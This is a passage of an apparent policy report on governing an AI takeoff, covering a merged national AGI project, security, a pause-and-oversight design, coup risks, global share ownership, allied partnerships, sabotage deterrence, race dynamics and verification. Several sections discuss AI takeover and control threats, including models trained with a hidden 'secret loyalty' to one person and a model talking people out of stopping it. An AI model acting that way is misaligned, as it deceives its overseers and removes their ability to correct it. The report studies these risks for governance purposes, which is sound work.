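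*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* questions whether the state needs to control the industry. If AI is an input that thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and data, a government can keep military uses of AI secret and leave the rest alone. This describes AI in 2026 fairly well, but it would describe a takeoff less well, because the most important systems would be those building their own successors, and there might be only one or two of them.

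### How much racing would a merger remove?

AI companies race because each fears that a competitor will overtake it if it stops to check its models. Merging them into one national project would remove domestic competitors, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that the benefit is smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might still compete with each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some benefits, because companies examine each other's products and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

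Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and six months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory. The table shows, with these invented numbers, how long the leader could stop work before a rival caught up, assuming its rivals kept going.

| Arrangement | Longest safe pause |
|---|---|
| Separate American companies, no common rule | 2 months |
| One American project, China's pace unchanged | 6 months |
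| One project, and pooled chips add two months to its lead | 8 months |
| One project, and China responds by halving the gap | 3 months |
| One project, and Chinese spies copy its best model | None |
| Separate American companies, all bound by the same pause | 6 months |

In this example, a merger gains four months, but so does a rule that makes every American company pause together. A merger is the better choice only if the government cannot write and enforce such a rule, or if pooling the companies' chips lengthens the lead. In December 2026 no binding rule existed, so a merger would have gained time. But a government strong enough to merge Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI work could probably make all three pause, with much less disruption.

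Forethought is unsure whether a single national project would increase the American lead. Pooling chips should speed up the project, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might respond by centralising its own work, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

The project's leaders would also have to be willing to pause while they were ahead. If Congress had funded the project to beat China, the leaders would find it hard to justify stopping, however large their lead. They might also misjudge that lead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven them to take risks.

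Another argument for merging, unrelated to speed, is that each independent project is another chance for somebody to lose control of a powerful model. If four companies each had a 5% chance of doing so, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one did would be about 19%. A single project would be safer if its own risk were lower than that. But the companies use similar methods, so their failures would probably be related, which lowers the 19%. A merged project would therefore need to keep its risk well below 19%, while facing a more intense race with other countries and having no domestic competitor to watch it.

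### Spies, secrecy and staff

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would justify a national project, because no private company could withstand Chinese intelligence once stealing the weights became its top priority. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up such a project, concludes that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Neither claim is easy to check from public evidence. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) cites RAND's five-level security scale, on which only the top two levels protect against determined states. In 2024 no company had reached the third level.

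Reaching the top security levels would change daily life in a laboratory. Belfield describes staff working in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones or ordinary office software. Investigators would ask about their finances, drug use and sexual preferences, and staff might need permission to attend a conference abroad. Many government sites employ only citizens, but an American company generally cannot adopt that rule unless the government requires it to, so companies are unlikely to go this far alone.

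The government could impose or provide this security at several companies without merging them. A merger would be necessary only if officials could protect one site but not four. Forethought does not see why that would be true, though it says it has no special expertise in security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it would have more people to bribe or blackmail than the separate companies had. Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China.

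Tight security would drive away some staff, and a citizens-only rule would keep foreign researchers away from the models, as the June order did at Anthropic for two weeks. Losing these people would be tolerable only if the project kept the specialists it needed to check its models, or if the models no longer needed so much checking. Nobody could confirm the latter without specialists.

Secrecy also removes outside checks such as Amazon's tests of Fable 5. In a classified project, the people best placed to find a fault would work for the people whom that fault would embarrass. Belfield notes that secrecy helped produce the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" panics of the Cold War, because few people could check the claims that drove the arms race. A secret project would be safer than an open industry only if staff could report faults and somebody had to act on those reports.

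Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. Aschenbrenner wanted the project to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, to leave time to secure the laboratories, brief officials and combine the teams. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, it is too late to start that early. A government that merged the companies during a six-month takeoff would be moving researchers, chips and weights to new sites just when people most needed to watch the models.

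### A design with seven safety measures

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national project less dangerous if one happens, without taking a position on whether one is desirable. The design draws on expert interviews and precedents from other dangerous work.

| Measure | How it would work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a danger list | CRITIC, the alert system for urgent intelligence |
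| Pauses | Any technical worker can stop a training run; longer stops need approval from more senior people | The cord that lets Toyota workers stop the production line |
| Board | Civilian experts approve or refuse larger training runs and new internal uses of models | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks whether safety methods work; another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage | Special inspectors general |
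| Geopolitics division | Analysts separate from the builders track rival states and prepare plans for crises | The American plan for nuclear war |
| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty limiting AI | A joint US-Soviet experiment on nuclear tests in 1988 |
| Plan for automated research | The board limits how much authority AI researchers have and how far they may speed up the work | None given |

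The reporting system is meant to get bad news to the top faster. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay in getting critical intelligence to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously before a panel, which would have to settle the matter.

One worried employee could order a pause, and a designated official would carry it out. That official would have no contact with the model, in case it could talk people out of stopping it. The employee might have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If the danger looked credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Saboteurs could abuse this power, but requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit the damage. The president could also order a pause directly.

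The technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, at four points: before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it new permissions. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. This design covers internal deployment, which American rules in December 2026 mostly left to the companies.

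The limit on automated research matters most in a fast takeoff. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to do at least 30 times as much checking to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore cap the speed-up. A project with no domestic competitors can keep a cap more easily, although foreign rivals would still put pressure on it.

Most of these measures could apply to private companies too. The particular advantage of a single project is that everybody would have the same danger thresholds, so no American developer would gain by being the least careful. The board is the weak point because its decisions would be binding only with an act of Congress, and a new statute might take 18 months to have any effect. A project that the White House assembled in a hurry would probably start without a binding board.

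The design also conflicts with the usual reason for having a national project. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced models before they can be trained, so pauses are likely and the project would be slow. Aschenbrenner wants a project largely because he expects a race that America has to win. If a safety case failed while officials were hearing that China was catching up, the design would protect people only if the board could refuse to proceed and the president accepted the refusal.

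### Who would control it?

Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal power grab among the crises to plan for, and suggests that stopping one might take an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Anyone seizing a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A small group with the only superhuman AI systems might use them to do the same work, including surveillance, propaganda, cyberattacks and planning, and would then need far fewer people who could refuse.

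Aschenbrenner cites this danger as a reason for a state project. He thinks the head of a private lab could plausibly overthrow the US government without help from the lab's staff, most of whom AI would have replaced by then. He would rather have a public chain of command, with courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. But generals can block illegal orders because carrying them out depends on the generals' cooperation. If AI systems did that work, the protection would survive only if the systems were trained to refuse illegal orders and nobody could secretly undo that training.

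Nuclear command is also a poor model of shared control. War on the Rocks notes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that members of Congress have tried to limit that power for first use. During the Manhattan Project, even the vice president, Harry Truman, did not know what the government was building. Aschenbrenner thinks a new project should not repeat that, and suggests that the Senate confirm its main officials.

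Forethought identifies several ways in which a merger makes a coup easier:

- The project can keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor is pushing it to sell them.
- Someone could train a "secret loyalty" into the models, so that they appear to serve the public but work for one person. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and access to find it.
- The project and the government would become less independent of each other, leaving fewer powerful institutions able to resist.

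Forethought's proposed safeguards for a single project would split up some of that power. The project might do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Rules could restrict its right to make money, buy media companies or lobby politicians. For separate companies, Forethought suggests making the leader sell cheap access to models near its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. Selling the weights would keep the leader from getting too far ahead, but it would also give spies more places to find powerful weights.

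All these safeguards are easier to abandon inside a single project. A monopoly could stop selling good models without losing customers to a competitor. Forethought has found no convincing reason why a project would obey its checks and balances once it was powerful enough to ignore them.

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it stresses that the question is very uncertain. The judgement depends partly on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Forethought puts the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thought the danger was much greater, and that a merger would reduce it, could reasonably accept a higher risk of a coup. Forethought also thinks the difference between a good and a bad project matters more than the difference between one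 project and several. In a fast takeoff, this is a reason not to merge, because officials could merge companies by pressure and contract much sooner than they could build the institutions a good project needs.

### Spreading ownership instead

Bostrom (2025) has since proposed an alternative to state control in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to confiscate them. Investors, including powerful ones abroad, would then have a reason to defend the companies' independence, and foreign states could share in the result by investing rather than through racing or sabotage. The model would use existing company law and resembles the current industry, so it would not require years of negotiation over a new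 institution.

Bostrom argues that a project owned by shareholders around the world would be fairer than an American project. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, and if they controlled a project equally, everyone else would have no say. That arrangement scores about 0.96 on the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. Bostrom estimates that world share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and people in poor countries would have little influence under either.

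Several features of Bostrom's plan would make it difficult for a government to seize the company. The company could keep data centres and intellectual property abroad. Foreign states might even hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would shut down unless enough of those states kept sending approval. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to this. In June 2026 it barred all foreign nationals from using two models, and the plan could let some foreign governments switch off American data centres. The same protections could also obstruct a government with good reason to step in. Bostrom would let regulators stop dangerous work, but a developer that kept its weights in several countries could be harder to stop.

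Shares can be widely owned while a few holders control most of the votes. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. If 1% of the shares had a thousand votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom wants both votes and profits to be spread widely, but he expects founders to be among those holding the shares with the most votes.

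Shareholders may also oppose a pause. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of that. A company with these commitments and investors who expect results every quarter has a strong reason to keep going, even if its own safety researchers want to stop. Bostrom replies that shareholders care about more than profit when a product could change or end their lives, and that a public benefit corporation, whose charter includes a social purpose, has more room to sacrifice earnings.

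Bostrom concedes that ordinary regulation could not keep up with a fast takeoff. Somebody would have to make quick decisions, so the company might need government representatives inside it, an oversight board or a formal partnership with the state. It would then differ from a national project only in degree. He also concedes that China would probably continue its own work whatever shares it held, though perhaps with less urgency.

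### Sharing control among allies

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership led by the United States, with members such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It would start with one training run, then build a larger computing cluster for each new generation of models. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first to the partnership, and eventually perhaps only to it. Exclusive sales would end private frontier training without a ban. Older chips would go to licensed companies, which could also adapt the partnership's models and sell access to them.

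Belfield ranks the proposal against private and purely national projects, with 1 as the best score.

| Quality | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding hostile races | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peacefulness | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Resistance to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

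The allied partnership ranks first on five of the seven criteria, but the rankings are Belfield's own judgement and the criteria are not equally important. In a fast takeoff, the partnership's last place on feasibility could outweigh everything else.

The argument for including allies is that they make secret decisions harder. An American president planning a surprise attack with advanced AI would have to hide it from partners who knew when training runs happened and how much compute they used. China might therefore feel less threatened, and could receive some of the same safety reports. Allies also have bargaining power, because making the best chips requires Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

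But Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions and only consult its allies. Their main threat would be to withdraw, which would do the most harm while the project still needed their chips and money. Once the project had a superhuman system, leaving might hurt the allies more than the Americans. More members would also give spies more opportunities. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

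Allied control would also take a long time to arrange. Belfield thinks the whole set of institutions may take years or decades to set up, and expects decisions to build larger clusters to come every one to two years. If a takeoff began in 2027, the partners might still be negotiating the first training run.

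## Rival states

Merging a country's AI companies would end the race between them, but it would give foreign governments a single large project to fear. Those governments can steal an American developer's models, recruit its staff, sabotage its data centres, and threaten or negotiate with Washington. Any of these could disrupt a takeoff plan as badly as an order from the developer's own government.

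### What a foreign government can do

A rival state's cheapest option is to steal a model's weights, which gives it the result of a training run without paying for one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) place AI companies at the second or third level of RAND's security scale and doubt that any quick fix could raise them to the top two levels within a few months. A developer that waited for a six-month takeoff to begin before tightening its security would probably do its most dangerous research while its weights could still be stolen.

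A stolen model would not close the whole gap, because the thief also needs chips to run it. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even with the same models. During a takeoff, a laboratory with a fifth of its competitor's compute could run only about a fifth as many copies of the model to do research. A rival that hired or bribed a few senior specialists would learn how to build the next model as well as run the current one.

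Delaney lists methods of sabotage that range from the deniable to the catastrophic: cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, criminals hired to cut cables, the murder of leading researchers, missile strikes on data centres, and nuclear explosions high above the United States. Such explosions could wreck electronics across the country and set AI back by years. Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to use the later methods than the earlier ones. A state could also do damage by falsely claiming to have hidden malicious code in a rival's model, because the rival's armed forces might then be afraid to use it.

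### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the reasoning behind MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

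1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might dominate every other state, including those with nuclear arms.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use the system peacefully.
3. They would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish.
4. They are able to, because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.
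5. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from trying to reach superintelligence first, so it holds back or negotiates.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter a rival's AI project mainly by threatening the project itself. They would start with covert sabotage and, if the project continued, escalate to open cyberattacks, missiles and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction (MAD) in that states threaten to attack before a project succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

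For this to work, each state has to know what the other is doing. Its intelligence agencies would watch chips, data centres and the work of leading scientists, and inspections might later supplement this. The suggested red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without people. States could still use AI to assist human researchers.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and not to harden them against attack. Barnett and Scher point to a precedent for the last request, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their own missile defences so that nuclear deterrence would keep working.

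Delaney, who has also co-written a critique of MAIM, estimates how likely it is to slow American AI. There is about a 70% chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, there is about a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

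0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Raising each figure by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The figures are one person's guesses, but even 15% is high enough for a developer to plan for, because a six-month delay could use up its whole lead.

### Would the threat work?

Rival states would find it hard to tell when an American laboratory had crossed the red line. AI already does much of the work at some of these laboratories while people still direct it, and the AI's share grows a little with each model. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because no single step looks like the one that justifies an attack. METR needed 11 weeks to judge how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, even with the company's help. Chinese intelligence would have to make the same judgment without that help.

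Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress toward superintelligence could be disastrous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is close to superintelligence and start to sabotage it, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. Officials could also miss a real breakthrough because it came from a better method instead of more chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a strong model built for much less than American frontier models cost.

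Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. But a cyberattack that blacks out a country is rare and unmistakable, while AI research goes on every day, so a state could cross an unclear line in its research without meaning to.

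Inspections would make the line clearer, but David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the argument for them is circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't credibly threaten to punish violations that they need inspections to detect. He also fears that a recursion could run too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections, and forecasts by the AI Futures Project and Forethought support this. But a foreign government would take longer to notice than the developer's own, so a six-month takeoff might leave it very little time to respond.

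Critics warn that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja see no problem, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. That is true, but they also want to use the early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack would be a poor warning, and the victim might blame the wrong country.

Escalation is the most serious danger. In 2018 the Trump administration's review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was more dangerous than American superintelligence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the danger comes from the race itself, since frightened states would consider attacking each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Agreed steps would at least give them a chance to stop. This is a fair answer for states that accept the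 steps, but it is less reassuring if one of them hardens its data centres and promises massive retaliation, which Wildeford and Delaney describe as an option for Washington.

The critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy, and they can spread training across many sites or move it underground. Abecassis says that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both down but stopped neither. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that compute is concentrated today and that protecting it would take a rival time and money. In 2026 the American companies were still building enormous data centres, which supports their argument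 for now.

The criticisms give good reasons to doubt that threats would keep either country from racing, but much weaker reasons to expect that neither would attempt sabotage. The risk of sabotage matters more to a developer. Other researchers would rather make attacks less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want a more resilient AI industry, while Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Both approaches conflict with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable.

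### Does a race defeat itself?

The best case for racing rests on four assumptions, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out before arguing against it:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- A state that alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- Other countries' security and prosperity depend on which state that is.
- Some other state is racing, or soon will be.

If all four are true, a country that slows down doesn't avoid the danger, because a less friendly government builds the same technology. Supporters of racing add that a general slowdown would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced models both to study and to help with the work. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable,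 while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the case for racing a mathematical form. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize, V, is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of striking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If I is 1 and π is one half, the prize has to exceed 102 for a strike to be worthwhile when D is 100, and 1,002 when D is 1,000. Waiting therefore becomes more attractive as the damage from retaliation grows. In the AGI race, D drops out of the equation if the rival will go ahead anyway with the same risk of disaster, because a state that waits would suffer the same catastrophe if its rival lost control. Under that condition, even a worse catastrophe gives neither side a reason to wait.

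Supporters of racing to superintelligence usually assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from the same assumptions. A rival that expected the leader to gain such an advantage would have a reason to go to war before the leader finished. A developer rushing to stay ahead would also be more likely to lose control of its system. If it succeeded, the power it had created could undermine the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

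Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing weakens safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Even solving alignment, the problem of making AI act as its makers intend, would remove only one of the five catastrophic risks they list. The others include misuse by whoever controls the AI and a war to stop a rival from getting it.

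Supporters of racing think the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The table uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative scores for the prisoner's dilemma and swaps the top two for the trust dilemma.

| Outcome for your country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
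|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 4 |
| You race and your rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 2 |
| You hold back and your rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Holding back is better if the chance that your rival does so is | Never high enough | Above two thirds |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a two-sided race is worse than its supporters claim, and lower its score from 2 to 1. In the trust dilemma, this reduces how likely the rival must be to cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice, from two thirds to a half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing remains the better choice.

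The two sides therefore disagree about whether winning alone is better than both countries holding back. That depends mostly on the chance that the winner loses control of its AI or provokes a war. If a safe victory scores 4, restraint on both sides scores 3 and a catastrophe scores 0, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint once the chance of catastrophe passes 25%. If a catastrophe scores minus 10, because it could kill everyone, the threshold falls to about 7%. With the second set of scores, people who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and people who put it at 20% can accept the same reasoning and give opposite advice.

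People who favour mutual restraint still need a reason to expect it from the rival. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's methods lead to superintelligence. If they are right about Chinese thinking, an American race could create the competitor it was meant to beat. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. Dung co-wrote three of the papers with this outlook, all except Katzke and Futerman's, so those three are not independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say they are unsure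 what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race.

### When restrictions move the work abroad

A government that restricts AI at home may push some of it abroad, an effect that policy analysts call leakage. Customers can switch to a foreign model within hours. Researchers and investors take longer to leave, but they do more to help a rival build its next model.

How much leakage matters depends on the size of the lead. In spring 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. Suppose that is still the gap, and that an American rule halves the pace of development at home. The lead disappears when

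6 + 0.5t = r × t

where t is the number of months since the rule took effect and r is China's pace compared with before.

| What happens to China's pace | How long the American lead lasts |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 12 months |
| It rises by 20%, because customers, staff and money move there | About 8½ months |
| It falls by 20%, because Chinese developers had been copying American advances | 20 months |

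The outcome in the last row is a serious possibility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its model on answers from the leader's model. If the leader slows down, its followers have less to copy.

American companies already use Chinese models by choice. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees found that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and wanted to bar the models from federal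 contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The report shows that customers would have alternatives if Washington took an American model off the market, as it did with Fable 5. It is not evidence that American restrictions push customers to Chinese models, since these companies were free to choose American ones.

Washington's main tool against leakage is control over chips. China can buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence but nothing more advanced. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent saw few Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to develop its own chips, and that he thought it was "probably many years behind".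 He had an interest in making the controls sound successful. If he is right, the controls limit China's compute now but also give it a reason to become independent of American chips.

Some chips also get past the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Smuggling matters most if it supplies a single large cluster, because thousands of chips in one data centre could train a strong model, while the same number scattered among small buyers would do little for a takeoff.

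### What the two governments have agreed

In late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

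During a takeoff, a government alarmed by activity at a foreign data centre could use the incident channel to ask about it before escalating, although the other government might lie.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese version was broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

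TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement or what counts as a major operation. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. The agreement leaves both countries free to train whatever they like, so it would reduce the danger of an automated war without slowing a takeoff.

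### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit AI development itself would need a threshold that inspectors could measure. Abecassis would set it much earlier than Hendrycks and his co-authors would, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to detect than a change in how a laboratory does its research, but stopping there would also make countries give up some useful AI.

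An early line also gives inspectors more time. Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time", borrowed from nuclear arms control, for the time a country would need to build a dangerous system after breaking the rules. Suppose such a system takes 10²⁷ operations to train. A country with a million of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish in about 29 days, while one with 100,000 would need about 290 days. Inspectors who visited every three months could miss the shorter run entirely but would have about three chances to catch the longer one. Better training methods would shorten both times, so the limit on chips would have to fall as methods improved.

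Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Location checks would also make smuggling harder, since they could show that a chip sold to a buyer in one country was running in another. Neither method would detect a better algorithm, which researchers could develop in small experiments and keep on a laptop.

Some proposals would have an international agency monitor AI development. Belfield's plan for an allied partnership includes a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency would have a harder task, because its staff would need to look closely at what the chips in each data centre were doing, and a country might reasonably worry that some of the inspectors were spies. AI Frontiers warns that the access needed to monitor a rival's progress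 could also help a state steal the secrets behind it.

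## How the prospect of intervention changes developers' choices

A developer that expects the government to give it orders, require a licence or take it over will change its plans before any of this happens. It might rush to finish before officials can react, or hide its progress from them. It might seek the government's favour, or ask Congress for rules it can accept before a crisis leads to worse ones. It might move its work abroad, or slow down in the hope that officials will leave a careful company alone. Some of these choices make a takeoff safer and others make it much more dangerous, so a government can affect a takeoff even if it never intervenes.

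### When rushing pays

Rushing is the most dangerous of these responses, and a small model shows when it would tempt a developer. Suppose a company is close to a takeoff. It can proceed openly, testing each model properly and showing officials what it has, or it can skip some of the tests and try to finish first. The model uses five quantities:

- V is what finishing is worth to the developer if the work stays in its own hands.
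- S is what the developer keeps if the government intervenes.
- p₁ is the chance of intervention if it proceeds openly.
- p₂ is the chance of intervention if it rushes.
- x is the added chance of disaster from rushing. A disaster is worth zero.

A developer that proceeds openly can expect V − p₁(V − S). One that rushes can expect V − p₂(V − S) if it avoids disaster, which it does with probability 1 − x. Rushing therefore pays when

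(p₁ − p₂)(V − S) > x[V − p₂(V − S)]

The left side is the developer's gain from making intervention less likely, and the right side is its expected loss from extra disasters.

Suppose success is worth 100 to a developer if the government doesn't intervene and 60 if it does, while a disaster is worth 0. The chance of intervention is 50% if the developer proceeds openly and 20% if it rushes. Proceeding openly then has an expected value of 80. Rushing has an expected value of 92 before counting the added risk of disaster, so it is the better choice for the developer as long as that risk is below about 13%. If the risk is 10%, rushing is worth 82.8, and the developer would be accepting a one-in-ten chance of disaster to improve its own prospects by less than 4%.

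| Situation | S | p₁ | p₂ | Rushing pays if it adds less risk than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 50% | 20% | 13% |
| The government pays well and keeps the developer involved | 90 | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| The government takes the company for nothing | 0 | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| Officials get better at spotting a rush | 60 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Officials more often leave open developers alone | 60 | 30% | 20% | 4% |
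| Officials get tougher, but only with developers they can see | 60 | 80% | 20% | 26% |

A developer that expected the state to take its company without paying the owners, as Ackerman wants, would have a much stronger reason to rush than one that expected a fair price. But S includes more than money. Anthropic's founders might care less about the share price than about whether new management would keep their limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

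Predictability also weakens the motive to rush. If a developer knows what would make the government step in, it can avoid doing it, which lowers p₁. If it also knows what would happen afterwards, it need not assume the worst about S. Developers could not learn either of these things from the June order.

The last row describes the danger of strict rules with weak enforcement. American testing is voluntary, so the developers that take part are the ones officials know most about. If the government uses that information to punish them, other developers will learn to withhold theirs.

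### What the model omits

The model leaves out competitors. A developer that moves slowly may lose to a rival whether or not the government intervenes, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is hurrying because it fears rivals or intervention.

Scoring a disaster at zero counts the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy. If the developer cared enough about everyone else to score it at minus 100, the threshold in the starting case would fall from 13% to about 6%, and at minus 1,000 it would be about 1%. The developer also has to estimate x, and people who want to go ahead tend to judge the risks to be small.

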